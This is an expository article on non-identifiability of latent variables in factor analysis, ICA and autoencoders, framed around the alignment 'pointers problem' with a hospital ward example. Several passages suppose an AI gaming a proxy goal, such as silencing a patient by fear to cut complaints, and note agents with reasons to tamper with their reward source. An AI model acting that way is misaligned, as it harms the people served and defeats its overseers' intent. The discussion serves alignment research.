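# Non-identifiability of latent variables and the problem of pointing at learned concepts

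## World models, hidden variables and what it means to point at a concept

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that isn't observed directly but helps explain or predict what is. Examples include extraversion in psychology, business confidence in economics and pain in medicine. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different sets of latent variables would fit even unlimited observations equally well. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this problem to factor analysis, a classical method for explaining many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. The problem recurs in neural networks, which predict their data using internal quantities that are learned in training rather than specified by a programmer. To give such a network a goal about a patient's pain, a designer has to tie the goal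 to something inside the network, and the data may not determine what that something is.

Take a patient on a hospital ward. Pain and fatigue are hidden. A nurse observes how often the patient complains and how long the patient stays in bed. Measure all four quantities as deviations from the average patient, in convenient units, and suppose that

complaints = 2 × pain + fatigue
time in bed = pain + 2 × fatigue.

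The function that turns latent variables into observations is the mixing function. Someone who knows it can calculate the latent variables from the observations. In this example, pain is (2 × complaints − time in bed) / 3, so a patient with 5 units of complaints and 4 of time in bed has 2 units of pain and 1 of fatigue. If the observations are noisy, the same calculation gives only a range of likely values. The difficulty arises because a learner receives only pairs of numbers such as 5 and 4, and has to infer both the latent variables and the mixing function from them.

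A world model uses latent variables to predict observations. Both people, such as the nurse, and machines can have one. The term is used loosely. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) find it applied to simulators, predictors of the next observation, compressed representations of a scene and whatever knowledge a large generative model stores implicitly. They would reserve "causal world model" for something that also covers actions, mechanisms and utilities. The simpler definition above is enough for the question of pointing at a concept.

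### The pointers problem

The nurse wants the patient to be in less pain, and fewer complaints are only evidence of that. A machine that aimed to reduce complaints could succeed by making the patient afraid to speak, and the nurse would count this as a failure even if nobody ever found out.

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, turned this observation into a general problem. He models a person as an agent who has a causal world model and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. The inputs to the utility function are mostly latent variables of that world model: other people, trees and cars rather than the light that reaches the eye. The person cares about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. But the variables are defined only inside the person's model. An AI system that adopts this model inherits its errors and may predict badly. An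 AI system that uses a better model may have no variables that the utility function can take as input. Wentworth therefore asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do. He also asks what "correspond" would have to mean before anyone could build an objective on it. In these terms, pointing at a concept means specifying which function of a model's internal variables a goal refers to.

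The "if any" matters because a person's concept may correspond to nothing in the world. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but an accurate world model has no variable corresponding to the ghosts' happiness. Wentworth's second example is the perpetual motion machine, which people can conceive of although none is likely to exist. Trees, by contrast, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so a learner with a very different world model could still pick up the pattern. Pain is presumably more like trees than ghosts in this respect.

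Asking people for their preferences does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that the pictures barely show. The person does not notice and ranks that world as high as the others, so the system ends up favouring worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news. Watching behaviour can also miss what people value, since they care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

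Wentworth took the name from posts by Abram Demski, who had been asking how to point a learning system robustly at what people want. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes agents that try to predict their future reward, and so have a reason to tamper with its source, from agents that judge plans by their current utility function. One reviewer of Wentworth's post called the question important but not especially novel, crediting Demski and noting a close resemblance to the "ontological crisis" described in Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

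De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean the model in which an agent describes its environment. Suppose an agent's goal refers to states of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a room at some temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic objects, and the new ontology may not mention them at all. De Blanc proposed constructing a map φ from new states to old ones and scoring each new state by the utility of its image. He chose φ, together with a return map, so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible. In each simulation, a state is translated into the other model, which predicts the effect of an action. The result is then translated back and compared with the first model's own prediction.

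De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes a corridor has four cells, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one with near certainty and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells, so the goal still picked out the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. It also needs both models written out in full, which is possible for a corridor, but nobody can write out the nurse's world model. The reviewer also objected that Wentworth's set-up gives the person one fixed world model, when people keep learning.

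### When the data cannot separate two models

Let θ stand for the full specification of a latent-variable model, meaning its mixing function and the probabilities of its latent variables. Each θ implies a probability p(x; θ) for every possible observation x. Two specifications θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent when p(x; θ) = p(x; θ′) for every x. A family of models is identifiable in the strict sense when observationally equivalent specifications are always the same specification:

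p(x; θ) = p(x; θ′) for every x ⟹ θ = θ′.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate non-identifiability with a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 84% both when μ and σ are 1 and when they are 2. A million tosses are enough to estimate the ratio closely, but no amount of data and no algorithm can recover μ and σ separately, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it.

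Strict identifiability is usually too much to ask, so the standard definition weakens the conclusion. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call a model identifiable up to ∼ when

p(x; θ) = p(x; θ′) for every x ⟹ θ ∼ θ′,

where ∼ is an equivalence relation. Such a relation sorts all the specifications into separate classes, and the data determine the class without determining the member. Everything then depends on how large the classes are. For ordinary deep latent-variable models, in which a neural network serves as the mixing function, Khemakhem and colleagues are blunt: a perfect fit guarantees that the model has the right distribution of observations, and it guarantees nothing about the latent variables. In the running example, a rotated pair of mixtures of pain and fatigue can fit exactly as well as the original pair.

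The size of a class depends on which transformations of the latent variables leave the observable distribution unchanged. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) proved in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that these are the transformations allowed by both the assumed family of mixing functions and the assumed family of latent distributions. Stronger assumptions about either family can therefore reduce the ambiguity.

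### A ladder of equivalence classes

Five kinds of class are common. We add two more hidden variables to the example, the ward's temperature and noise level, and two more observations, so that there is a variable 3 to point at. The true variables are now s₁ (temperature), s₂ (noise), s₃ (pain) and s₄ (fatigue), and a trained model has learned variables z₁ to z₄. Temperature and noise form one block, and pain and fatigue form another.

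| Rung | How learned variables relate to true ones | What a pointer to "variable 3" means |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | z = s | Pain, on its true scale |
| Componentwise | each zⱼ is an invertible function of one true variable, in unknown order | One true variable and nothing else, possibly not pain, on an unknown scale |
| Blockwise | each learned block is an invertible function of one true block | Some mixture within one block, such as pain with fatigue |
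| Linear | z = As, with A an unknown invertible matrix | A weighted sum of all four, with unknown weights |
| Any invertible map | z = h(s), with h unknown | An arbitrary function of all four |

Exact identification is almost never possible, but this is mostly harmless. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out that swapping the connections of two neurons in a hidden layer changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes. Kori and Russo describe a robot whose model may store a red block in the first slot and a blue one in the second, or the reverse. If the numbering of the robot's actions changes to match, its predictions and decisions stay the same.

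Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write the componentwise rung as zⱼ = ψⱼ(s_π(j)), where π is an unknown reordering and each ψⱼ is an unknown invertible function of a single variable. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) distinguishes this from a stricter version that leaves only order and scale open. Under the stricter version, equal steps in variable 3 correspond to equal steps in pain. Under the looser one, they may correspond to unequal steps. Both versions allow a reversal of direction, so an instruction to lower variable 3 could raise the patient's pain. To point at pain on this rung, someone still has to check which variable represents it and whether higher values mean more pain or less.

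Blockwise identifiability, as originally defined by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, means that the learned block contains all the information about the true block and no other information. Within the block, the learned variables can be any invertible function of the true ones. Changing z₃ while holding z₄ fixed may therefore shift pain and fatigue together, and by different amounts in two models that fit equally well. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, conclude that the complete block is the stable unit for intervening, provided that the record of which block represents which concept is updated whenever the representation changes. They expect such blocks to be common in practice. For example, sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's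 activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, can split one concept across several features.

The linear rung has no privileged variables, but pain is still a weighted sum of z₁ to z₄, so a pointer to it consists of four weights instead of an index. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) treats linear recovery as a precondition for anything better, because a network has to undo the nonlinear part of the mixing before its single variables can line up with single concepts. "Identifiability" can refer to two different comparisons. Roeder and colleagues compare two learned representations and show when a matrix connects them, whereas identifiability theory usually compares a learned representation with the true variables, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) stresses. Two learned representations could match up to a matrix and both be far from the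 true variables.

Neither blockwise nor linear identifiability is strictly stronger than the other. A blockwise guarantee rules out mixing between blocks but allows nonlinear distortion within them, whereas a linear guarantee allows all the variables to mix, but only linearly. Ranking blockwise above linear, as is usual, makes sense for someone who wants to keep unrelated concepts apart. Someone with labelled examples of pain might well prefer the linear guarantee, since four weights are easier to estimate than an unknown nonlinear function.

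At the weakest level of identifiability, the learned variables can be any invertible function of the true ones. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) places general deep latent-variable models at this level, with the sole restriction that the function be smooth. Because the function is invertible, the learned variables keep any information about pain, but the function that extracts it can be arbitrarily complicated. Interventions can also become more complicated. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with two binary variables that replaces the first with a variable recording whether the two differ. Setting the original first variable to 0 then means copying the second variable into the new first one, so the intervention depends on the second variable's current value.

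### Sharing, finding and needing

One question is whether two models share a variable, in the sense that some function of the machine's internal variables matches pain in the nurse's model. The ladder assumes that there is a true list of latent variables and that the learned variables carry the same information. But a person's model may be partly false, as when someone believes in ghosts, and then no result about recovering the true variables guarantees a match between person and machine.

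In the linear case, there is a set of weights that yields the shared variable, pain, but designers cannot identify it from complaints and bed rest alone. A machine could represent pain perfectly while its designers tie the goal to the wrong weights.

Some goals do not require the latent variables to be unique. Kori and Russo give the condition for a change of variables to preserve a goal: if T translates the states s of one model into those of another, the second model's utility Ũ must satisfy Ũ(a, T(s)) = U(a, s) for every action a. Sometimes the same utility formula works in both models. For example, pain² + fatigue² has the same value after any rotation of the two variables, so keeping this sum small does not require knowing which rotation a machine has learned, although keeping pain alone small does.

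## How different hidden variables can fit the same observations

A hospital with unlimited records of complaints and bed rest still could not tell pain and fatigue apart from certain mixtures of the two. Suppose that pain p and fatigue f vary independently across patients and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. As before,

complaints = 2p + f
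time in bed = p + 2f.

Complaints and time in bed then each have variance 2² + 1² = 5. Their covariance, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Together, these values form the covariance matrix [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

### Rotating the factors

Now describe the same patients with two other variables:

w₁ = (p + f)/√2
w₂ = (p − f)/√2.

The variable w₁ measures how unwell a patient is overall, and w₂ measures how far pain exceeds fatigue. They are also independent standard Gaussians. Solving for p and f and substituting gives

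complaints = (3w₁ + w₂)/√2
time in bed = (3w₁ − w₂)/√2.

Each variance is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and the covariance is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so the matrix is the same. The means and the covariance matrix determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models are observationally equivalent. A patient with 5 units of complaints and 4 of time in bed has p = 2 and f = 1 in one model, and w₁ ≈ 2.12 and w₂ ≈ 0.71 in the other. Data from more patients would not distinguish the models, because both imply the same matrix.

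The change from p and f to w₁ and w₂ turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them, but any other angle would work. If Z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and Q is any rotation or reflection, then QZ has the same distribution as Z, as Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting. A model with n observations and n factors has n² loadings (the coefficients that connect factors to observations), but a covariance matrix has only about n²/2 distinct entries. In the ward example, four loadings and three distinct entries leave one degree of freedom, which is the angle.

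One angle gives a model that looks simpler than the true one. Let u₁ = (2p + f)/√5 and u₂ = (2f − p)/√5. Then

complaints = √5 u₁
time in bed = (4u₁ + 3u₂)/√5.

Complaints now depend on a single hidden variable. Factor analysts often choose a rotation that leaves many loadings near zero, because the factors are then easier to interpret. Peeters (2026) recommends such rotations for this purpose in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*. On this ward, analysts who prefer zeros would choose u₁ and u₂ over pain and fatigue, because the true model has no zero loadings.

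The rotated factors fit the data as well as the original ones because the factors are Gaussian. If the mixing is linear and the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian, the data rule out rotated versions.

### Known loadings, undetermined factors

Even if the rotation and every loading are known, the factors are still not fixed when the observations contain noise. Edwin Wilson raised this problem in a 1928 review of a book by the psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman had explained the correlations among mental tests by a general intelligence factor, g, and Wilson pointed out that many different variables could serve as g. Louis Guttman later introduced a measure of how different these variables could be.

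The problem already appears with one factor and one observation. Suppose complaints = pain + noise, where pain and noise are independent standard Gaussians and the loading is known to be 1. The noise then meets every condition the model places on pain, because it has mean 0 and variance 1, and complaints are the sum of it and something independent of it. An analyst could therefore swap the labels "pain" and "noise" without contradicting the data or the model, even though the two candidates for "pain" are uncorrelated.

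The general case works the same way. We scale the factor to have a variance of 1 and write r² for the share of that variance that the observations predict.

1. Compute the best linear prediction of the factor from the observations. Call it m. Its variance is r².
2. Add a random quantity t that is independent of the observations and has variance 1 − r². The sum m + t has variance 1 and satisfies all the model's assumptions.
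3. Subtract t instead. The difference m − t satisfies them equally well, because t and −t have the same distribution.
4. The correlation between these two factors is the variance of m minus the variance of t, or r² − (1 − r²) = 2r² − 1.

No two valid factors can have a lower correlation, since all of them share m and the remainders t and −t are exact opposites. When r² = 0.5, the lowest correlation is 0, as in the example. When r² is smaller, the lowest correlation is negative, and when the observations carry no information about the factor, one valid factor can be the exact negative of another. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) treats 50% shared variance between the estimated and true factor as a minimum and 80% or 90% as a more reasonable benchmark. Two equally valid factors could still have a correlation of only 0.6 at 80%, or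 0.8 at 90%.

Psychometricians disagree about what this indeterminacy implies. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about the factor's value, which a probability distribution can express. In 1996 Michael Maraun defended the view that many distinct variables satisfy the definition of the factor. Peeters accepts that analysts should report the uncertainty but denies that this solves the problem, partly because the best prediction m has a variance of r², while the factor in the model has a variance of 1.

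Bartholomew's view seems adequate for pain, because the patient's pain has a definite value whether or not the nurse can work it out. That view suits g less well, since g has little definition beyond its role in the factor model. A latent variable learned by a machine may be closer to g, because training constrains its role in predicting the observations and nobody has defined it in any other way.

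Recording more kinds of observation reduces this indeterminacy, whereas adding patients does not. If a nurse records k symptoms, each equal to pain plus its own independent noise of variance 1, then r² = k/(k + 1). Four symptoms give an r² of 0.8, nine give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of observed variables goes to infinity, provided that each factor keeps influencing a fixed share of them with at least some minimum strength. This is encouraging for models trained on images or text, which contain many observed variables. However, adding observed variables does not resolve the ambiguity from rotation. If pain and fatigue are Gaussian, a thousand symptoms would determine the plane in which the two variables lie, but not which axes in that plane correspond to them.

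Peeters is less optimistic about abstract variables. In a hierarchy of factor models, each layer has fewer variables than the one below and serves as the evidence for the one above, so higher layers have less evidence to support them. Peeters expects that the hierarchy will eventually reach a layer that the one below carries no information about. This argument is a thought experiment that assumes every layer is noisy. If it is right, the problem affects goals in particular, because many things people care about are several steps removed from raw observations.

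### Independent components that are wrong

Independent component analysis, or ICA, searches for hidden variables that are statistically independent. It succeeds when the observations are linear mixtures of these variables and at most one of the variables is Gaussian. It does not succeed when the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function, as shown by a construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Georges Darmois in 1952.

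1. Replace each patient's complaints with their percentile among all patients. Call this z₁. It is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Take the patients who complain exactly as much as this one, and find the percentile of the patient's time in bed within that group. Call this z₂.
3. Within every such group, z₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Knowing z₁ therefore gives no information about z₂, and the two are independent.
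4. Stretch z₁ and z₂ separately until they have whatever distributions pain and fatigue are supposed to have. Stretching each variable on its own keeps them independent.

The result is two independent variables with the right distributions and an invertible function that maps them back to the observations. This solution satisfies every ICA criterion. But z₁ is only complaints on another scale, and z₂ is time in bed relative to what is usual for that level of complaints.

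The patient with 5 units of complaints and 4 of time in bed is at about the 98.7th percentile for complaints, so z₁ is about 0.987. Patients who complain this much spend an average of 4 units in bed, so z₂ is 0.5. The second component is therefore average, even though the patient has above-average pain and fatigue. In this Gaussian example, transforming z₁ and z₂ into standard Gaussians gives u₁ and u₂, the rotated pair with the simple loadings. With other distributions, the components are usually nonlinear mixtures of the true variables.

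Starting from complaints was arbitrary, and starting from time in bed gives a different solution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence is the only requirement. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one can also start from a new variable computed from both observations, then build a second variable independent of it. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because step 4 can reproduce any distribution.

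Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the Darmois construction produces independent components even when the true variables are dependent. If pain keeps patients awake and so causes fatigue, pain and fatigue are correlated, but the construction will still produce two independent variables. Finding independent components is therefore no evidence that the underlying causes are independent.

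In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that there are infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. They stressed that these ambiguities are nontrivial, unlike those in the linear case, where only matters such as the order and scale of the components remain undetermined.

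A family of this kind is easy to build for Gaussian pain and fatigue by rotating each patient by 20 degrees × (p² + f²), rather than rotating all patients by the same angle. Patients at the same distance from the average rotate by the same angle, so the bell-shaped distribution of patients stays the same. Each patient's distance also stays the same, so a decoder can calculate the angle and reverse the rotation. The first new variable is almost equal to pain for patients close to the average, but equals minus pain for patients at distance 3, where the angle is 180 degrees. Replacing 20 with any other number gives another solution.

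### The impossibility theorem and the 12,000 models

In the 2010s, many machine-learning researchers hoped to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images. Each variable in such a representation tracks one factor behind the images, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn these representations from arbitrary unlabelled data.

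Their theorem covers any model with two or more independent latent variables that have a probability density. For every such model, infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution of the latent variables unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. The proof extends the rotation trick to distributions that lack rotational symmetry. Suppose the model measures pain and fatigue as percentiles, which are uniformly distributed, and a patient is at the 97.7th percentile for pain and the 84.1st for fatigue.

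1. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian. The patient's values are 2 and 1.
2. Rotate the pair. With the 45-degree change used earlier, the values become 2.12 and 0.71.
3. Convert the new values back into percentiles, which gives 98.3 and 76.0.

Across all patients, the new percentiles are again uniform and independent. A mixing function that first reverses these steps and then proceeds as before produces the same observations. A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the old variables is completely entangled with respect to the new ones, and no method that uses only the observations can determine which set generated them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

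The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and real data may have more structure. Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, but concluded that it needs inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that suit the data.

They then tested whether the methods of the time had suitable biases. The six methods they tested were all versions of the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a few latent variables and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. A penalty pulls the latent variables towards independent standard Gaussians, and each method modifies this penalty differently. The team ran each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 runs. All the models had the same architecture, with ten latent variables. The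 images were simple, and their underlying factors were known, so the team could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the team attributed the rest to the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. Researchers could not reliably pick out the better models using quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error.

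Tuning a method on labelled data and then using the same settings on new data did not help much either. When only the random seed changed, the tuned settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9% when the measure also changed.

The large effect of the seed is consistent with a training objective that leaves many solutions nearly tied, so that chance decides among them. But runs that got stuck at poor solutions would also produce scattered scores, which weakens the evidence for the theorem. The study also covers only six methods from around 2018, on data described in the paper as toy-like. The failure of model selection is more troubling for someone who wants to point at a concept, because finding the well-disentangled models among the 12,600 required labels.

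Locatello and colleagues suggested three approaches: letting the learner interact with its environment, giving it weak supervision such as information about which images belong together, and using the order of events in time. Researchers had already begun working on the third approach. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) review nonlinear versions of ICA that rely on temporal structure or on an additional observed variable. Other researchers turned to causal representation learning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that this typically requires data collected under several interventions on the latent variables.

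### Any invertible map between encoder and decoder

The ambiguity is greatest when a model has to reconstruct its input and nothing constrains the distribution of its latent variables. Let an encoder e turn an observation x into latent variables e(x), and let a decoder d turn them back into an observation. Training minimises the average squared difference between x and d(e(x)). Now choose any invertible function h and define a new encoder and decoder:

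e′(x) = h(e(x))
d′(z) = d(h⁻¹(z)).

Then d′(e′(x)) = d(h⁻¹(h(e(x)))) = d(e(x)). The reconstruction is identical for every single input, so the loss is identical too, whatever the data.

Suppose the original encoder in the ward example recovers p and f exactly, and h turns them into z₁ = p + f² and z₂ = f. This function is invertible because f = z₂ and p = z₁ − z₂². The patient with p = 2 and f = 1 has z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1. The new decoder computes complaints as 2(z₁ − z₂²) + z₂ = 5 and time in bed as (z₁ − z₂²) + 2z₂ = 4, the same values the original decoder gives.

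Two things limit this freedom in practice. First, the new encoder and decoder must be functions that the networks can represent and learn, which excludes very complicated choices of h. Second, the loss may include more than the reconstruction error. In a variational autoencoder, it includes a penalty that rules out any h that would move the latent variables away from the Gaussian distribution. A rotation leaves this penalty unchanged if the encoder's random noise rotates too. But the encoders that Locatello and colleagues used had independent noise for each latent variable, and such noise generally does not stay independent after a rotation. Some rotations therefore changed the training loss even though they did not change the distribution of the observations. This inductive bias can arise without anyone intending it, and it favours particular axes whether or not they correspond to human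 concepts.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts inside language models. The autoencoder's training penalty favours sparsity, so a replacement solution has to be about as sparse as the original. Joshi and colleagues cite results from Hyvärinen and Pajunen and from Locatello and colleagues, and warn that a set of features can be sparse, reconstruct the activations well and be easy to interpret without being the only such set.

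### A goal written on one coordinate

Suppose that a designer inspects a trained model, decides that its first latent variable is pain, and instructs the machine to lower that variable.

If the model has learned w₁, the machine can succeed by relieving fatigue and leaving the pain alone. If the first variable is w₂ instead, the goal is worse. w₂ = (p − f)/√2 also falls when fatigue increases, so a drug that causes fatigue and has no effect on pain would count as progress.

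With noisy observations, the designer could tie the goal to the predicted factor m. In the single-observation example, m is half the complaints, so the machine's goal is to reduce complaints. Tying the goal to m + t instead gives the variable the right variance, but t is independent of everything the nurse observes and may have nothing to do with the patient's pain.

Even without noise, the first coordinate of a Darmois solution is complaints measured on a different scale. If the machine reads this coordinate from the ward's records, it can achieve the goal by frightening the patient into silence.

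The solution that rotates each patient by a different angle is harder to detect. A designer who checks the first coordinate against a few typical patients will find that it matches pain quite well. But when p² + f² exceeds 4.5, the angle passes 90 degrees and the coordinate gives pain a negative weight. This affects about one patient in ten, including many of the most unwell. Among patients at distance 3 from the average, those with the lowest values of the coordinate are in the most pain.

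With an arbitrary h, even the size of a change in z₁ has no fixed meaning. When z₁ = p + f², a one-unit fall in z₁ could mean that pain fell by one unit, or that fatigue fell from 1 to 0 while pain stayed the same.

Measuring predictive accuracy would not expose any of these mistakes. In the examples without noise, a designer who knew the right formula could still tie the goal to pain. Pain equals (w₁ + w₂)/√2 in the rotated model, (2u₁ − u₂)/√5 in the model with the simple loadings, and z₁ − z₂² in the last one.

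## Assumptions that single out the hidden variables from passive data

Each of those formulas for pain works only if you know which wrong model the machine has learned. Without that knowledge, a learner can narrow down the candidates by making an assumption about how the ward's records were generated. Five kinds of assumption work with passive data, meaning data collected without anyone deliberately changing the hidden variables. A false assumption can still lead to a unique but wrong answer.

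### Independent sources that are not Gaussian

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that ICA recovers independent hidden variables, or "sources", from an invertible linear mixture, up to their order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. The result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem from the 1950s. To identify economic shocks, *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) uses a form of the theorem in which two nontrivial mixtures of the same independent variables cannot be independent of each other unless those variables are Gaussian. If a learner finds independent combinations of the observations, they must therefore be the sources.

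In the ward example, suppose pain p and fatigue f are uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, so each has variance 1. The covariance matrix of complaints and time in bed is the same as before, but the learner can now use information in the data that the matrix doesn't capture.

1. Convert the observations into two uncorrelated variables with variance 1. One choice is (complaints + time in bed)/√18 and (complaints − time in bed)/√2. These turn out to be w₁ and w₂, the 45-degree mixtures of pain and fatigue.
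2. Compute the excess kurtosis of each variable, which is the average of its fourth power minus 3. A Gaussian variable scores 0. Both w₁ and w₂ score −0.6.
3. Rotate the axes and compute it again. At an angle θ from the true axes, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is about −0.95 at 20 degrees and −1.2 at 0.
4. Keep the axes where the score is furthest from zero. They are pain and fatigue.

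The method works because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the sources are the least Gaussian combinations available. The variables w₁ and w₂ are dependent because the value of w₁ limits the range of w₂. When w₁ is at its maximum of √6, pain and fatigue are both maximal, so w₂ must be 0. When w₁ is 0, w₂ can be anything from −√6 to √6.

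Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. With two sources, it takes only a few lines. Let ℓ_p and ℓ_f be the logarithms of the densities of pain and fatigue, and suppose that rotating the axes by θ produces two variables that are also independent. Their joint log density is then a function of one variable plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero. In terms of pain and fatigue, that derivative is

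sin θ cos θ × (ℓ_p″(p) − ℓ_f″(f)).

This is zero if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps or reverses the axes. Otherwise ℓ_p″(p) must equal ℓ_f″(f) for all values of p and f. That is possible only if both are constant, and a density whose log has a constant second derivative is Gaussian.

The order, sign and scale of the sources remain undetermined, and there must be at least as many observations as sources. If anxiety also affects complaints, the ward has three sources and two observations. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) explains that the mixing function may still be recoverable in such cases, but the sources are not. A designer could learn how strongly pain affects complaints but could not work out how much pain any particular patient is in.

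Non-Gaussianity is plausible for pain, since many people have none and a few have a great deal. Linear mixing is less plausible, and the Darmois construction shows that the result depends on it. Independence is the least plausible assumption, since pain keeps people awake.

### A context that changes the sources

Nonlinear mixing becomes manageable if the learner also observes a context u, such as the ward, the hour or the diagnosis. Khemakhem and colleagues proved this for a model they call the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE:

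p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] × exp[∑ⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)]
x = f(z) + noise.

Within a context, the latent variables are independent, and each has a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, Laplace and gamma distributions. Each latent variable has k functions Tᵢⱼ, whose weights λᵢⱼ depend on the context. The functions and the factor Qᵢ are the same in every context, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mixing function f can be any function that never sends two latent states to the same observation, but it must also be the same in every context.

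With n latent variables, the theorem requires nk + 1 contexts whose weights differ in enough ways that subtracting the weights of one context from those of the other nk gives an invertible matrix. If pain and fatigue are Gaussian and both their means and variances change, then k = 2 and the learner needs five contexts. If only the variances change, three are enough.

Consider three wards in which pain and fatigue are independent Gaussians with mean 0. Both have variance 1 on ward A. The variance of pain rises to 4 on ward B, and the variance of fatigue rises to 4 on ward C. The 45-degree mixtures w₁ and w₂ are independent on ward A but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 on ward B, so a rotation that fits one ward can fail on another. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the general result in the same way, since every additional context adds another set of independence conditions that a false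 solution has to satisfy.

The proof compares how common the same observation is in different contexts. The log density of an observation x is the log density of the latent variables behind it plus a term for how much f stretches or compresses the space around it. That term is unknown and may be very complicated, but it is the same on every ward, so subtraction removes it:

log p(x | ward B) − log p(x | ward A) = 3p²/8 − log 2.

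The left-hand side depends only on the records. The right-hand side depends only on pain, however complicated f is. Comparing wards C and A gives fatigue squared in the same way. A learner who does not know the variances cannot tell which weighted sum of p² and f² each comparison gives. But any two models that fit all three wards must agree on the comparisons, so a matrix A and a constant c connect them:

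T(f⁻¹(x)) = A T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + c.

The tildes mark the second model. Two further theorems reduce A to a reordering in most cases, for example when k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough. The model is then componentwise identifiable.

One important exception is a Gaussian model in which only the means change. If the wards differ only in their average pain and fatigue, a learner can rotate the latent variables along with their averages and fit every ward equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues also note that the simplest models recover only the square of each source. A high value could then mean far more pain than average or far less, and a machine told to lower that value would move pain toward the average.

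Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with five latent variables and 40 contexts of 1,000 samples each. They scored it by the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs learned variables with true ones and averages the absolute correlations. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the true variables. The simulated data satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment is evidence that the method works when those assumptions hold. It doesn't test whether they hold for real concepts. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the guarantee requires in practice: infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the latent variables given the data, and training that finds the global optimum.

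Another experiment tested an earlier method that trains a classifier to guess which context an observation came from. It used data constructed so that a single observed variable was enough to identify the context. The classifier became highly accurate without separating the sources at all.

The published paper extended the identifiability result to discrete observations. The team later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments still suggested that identification might be possible. The discrete case matters for language models because text consists of discrete symbols.

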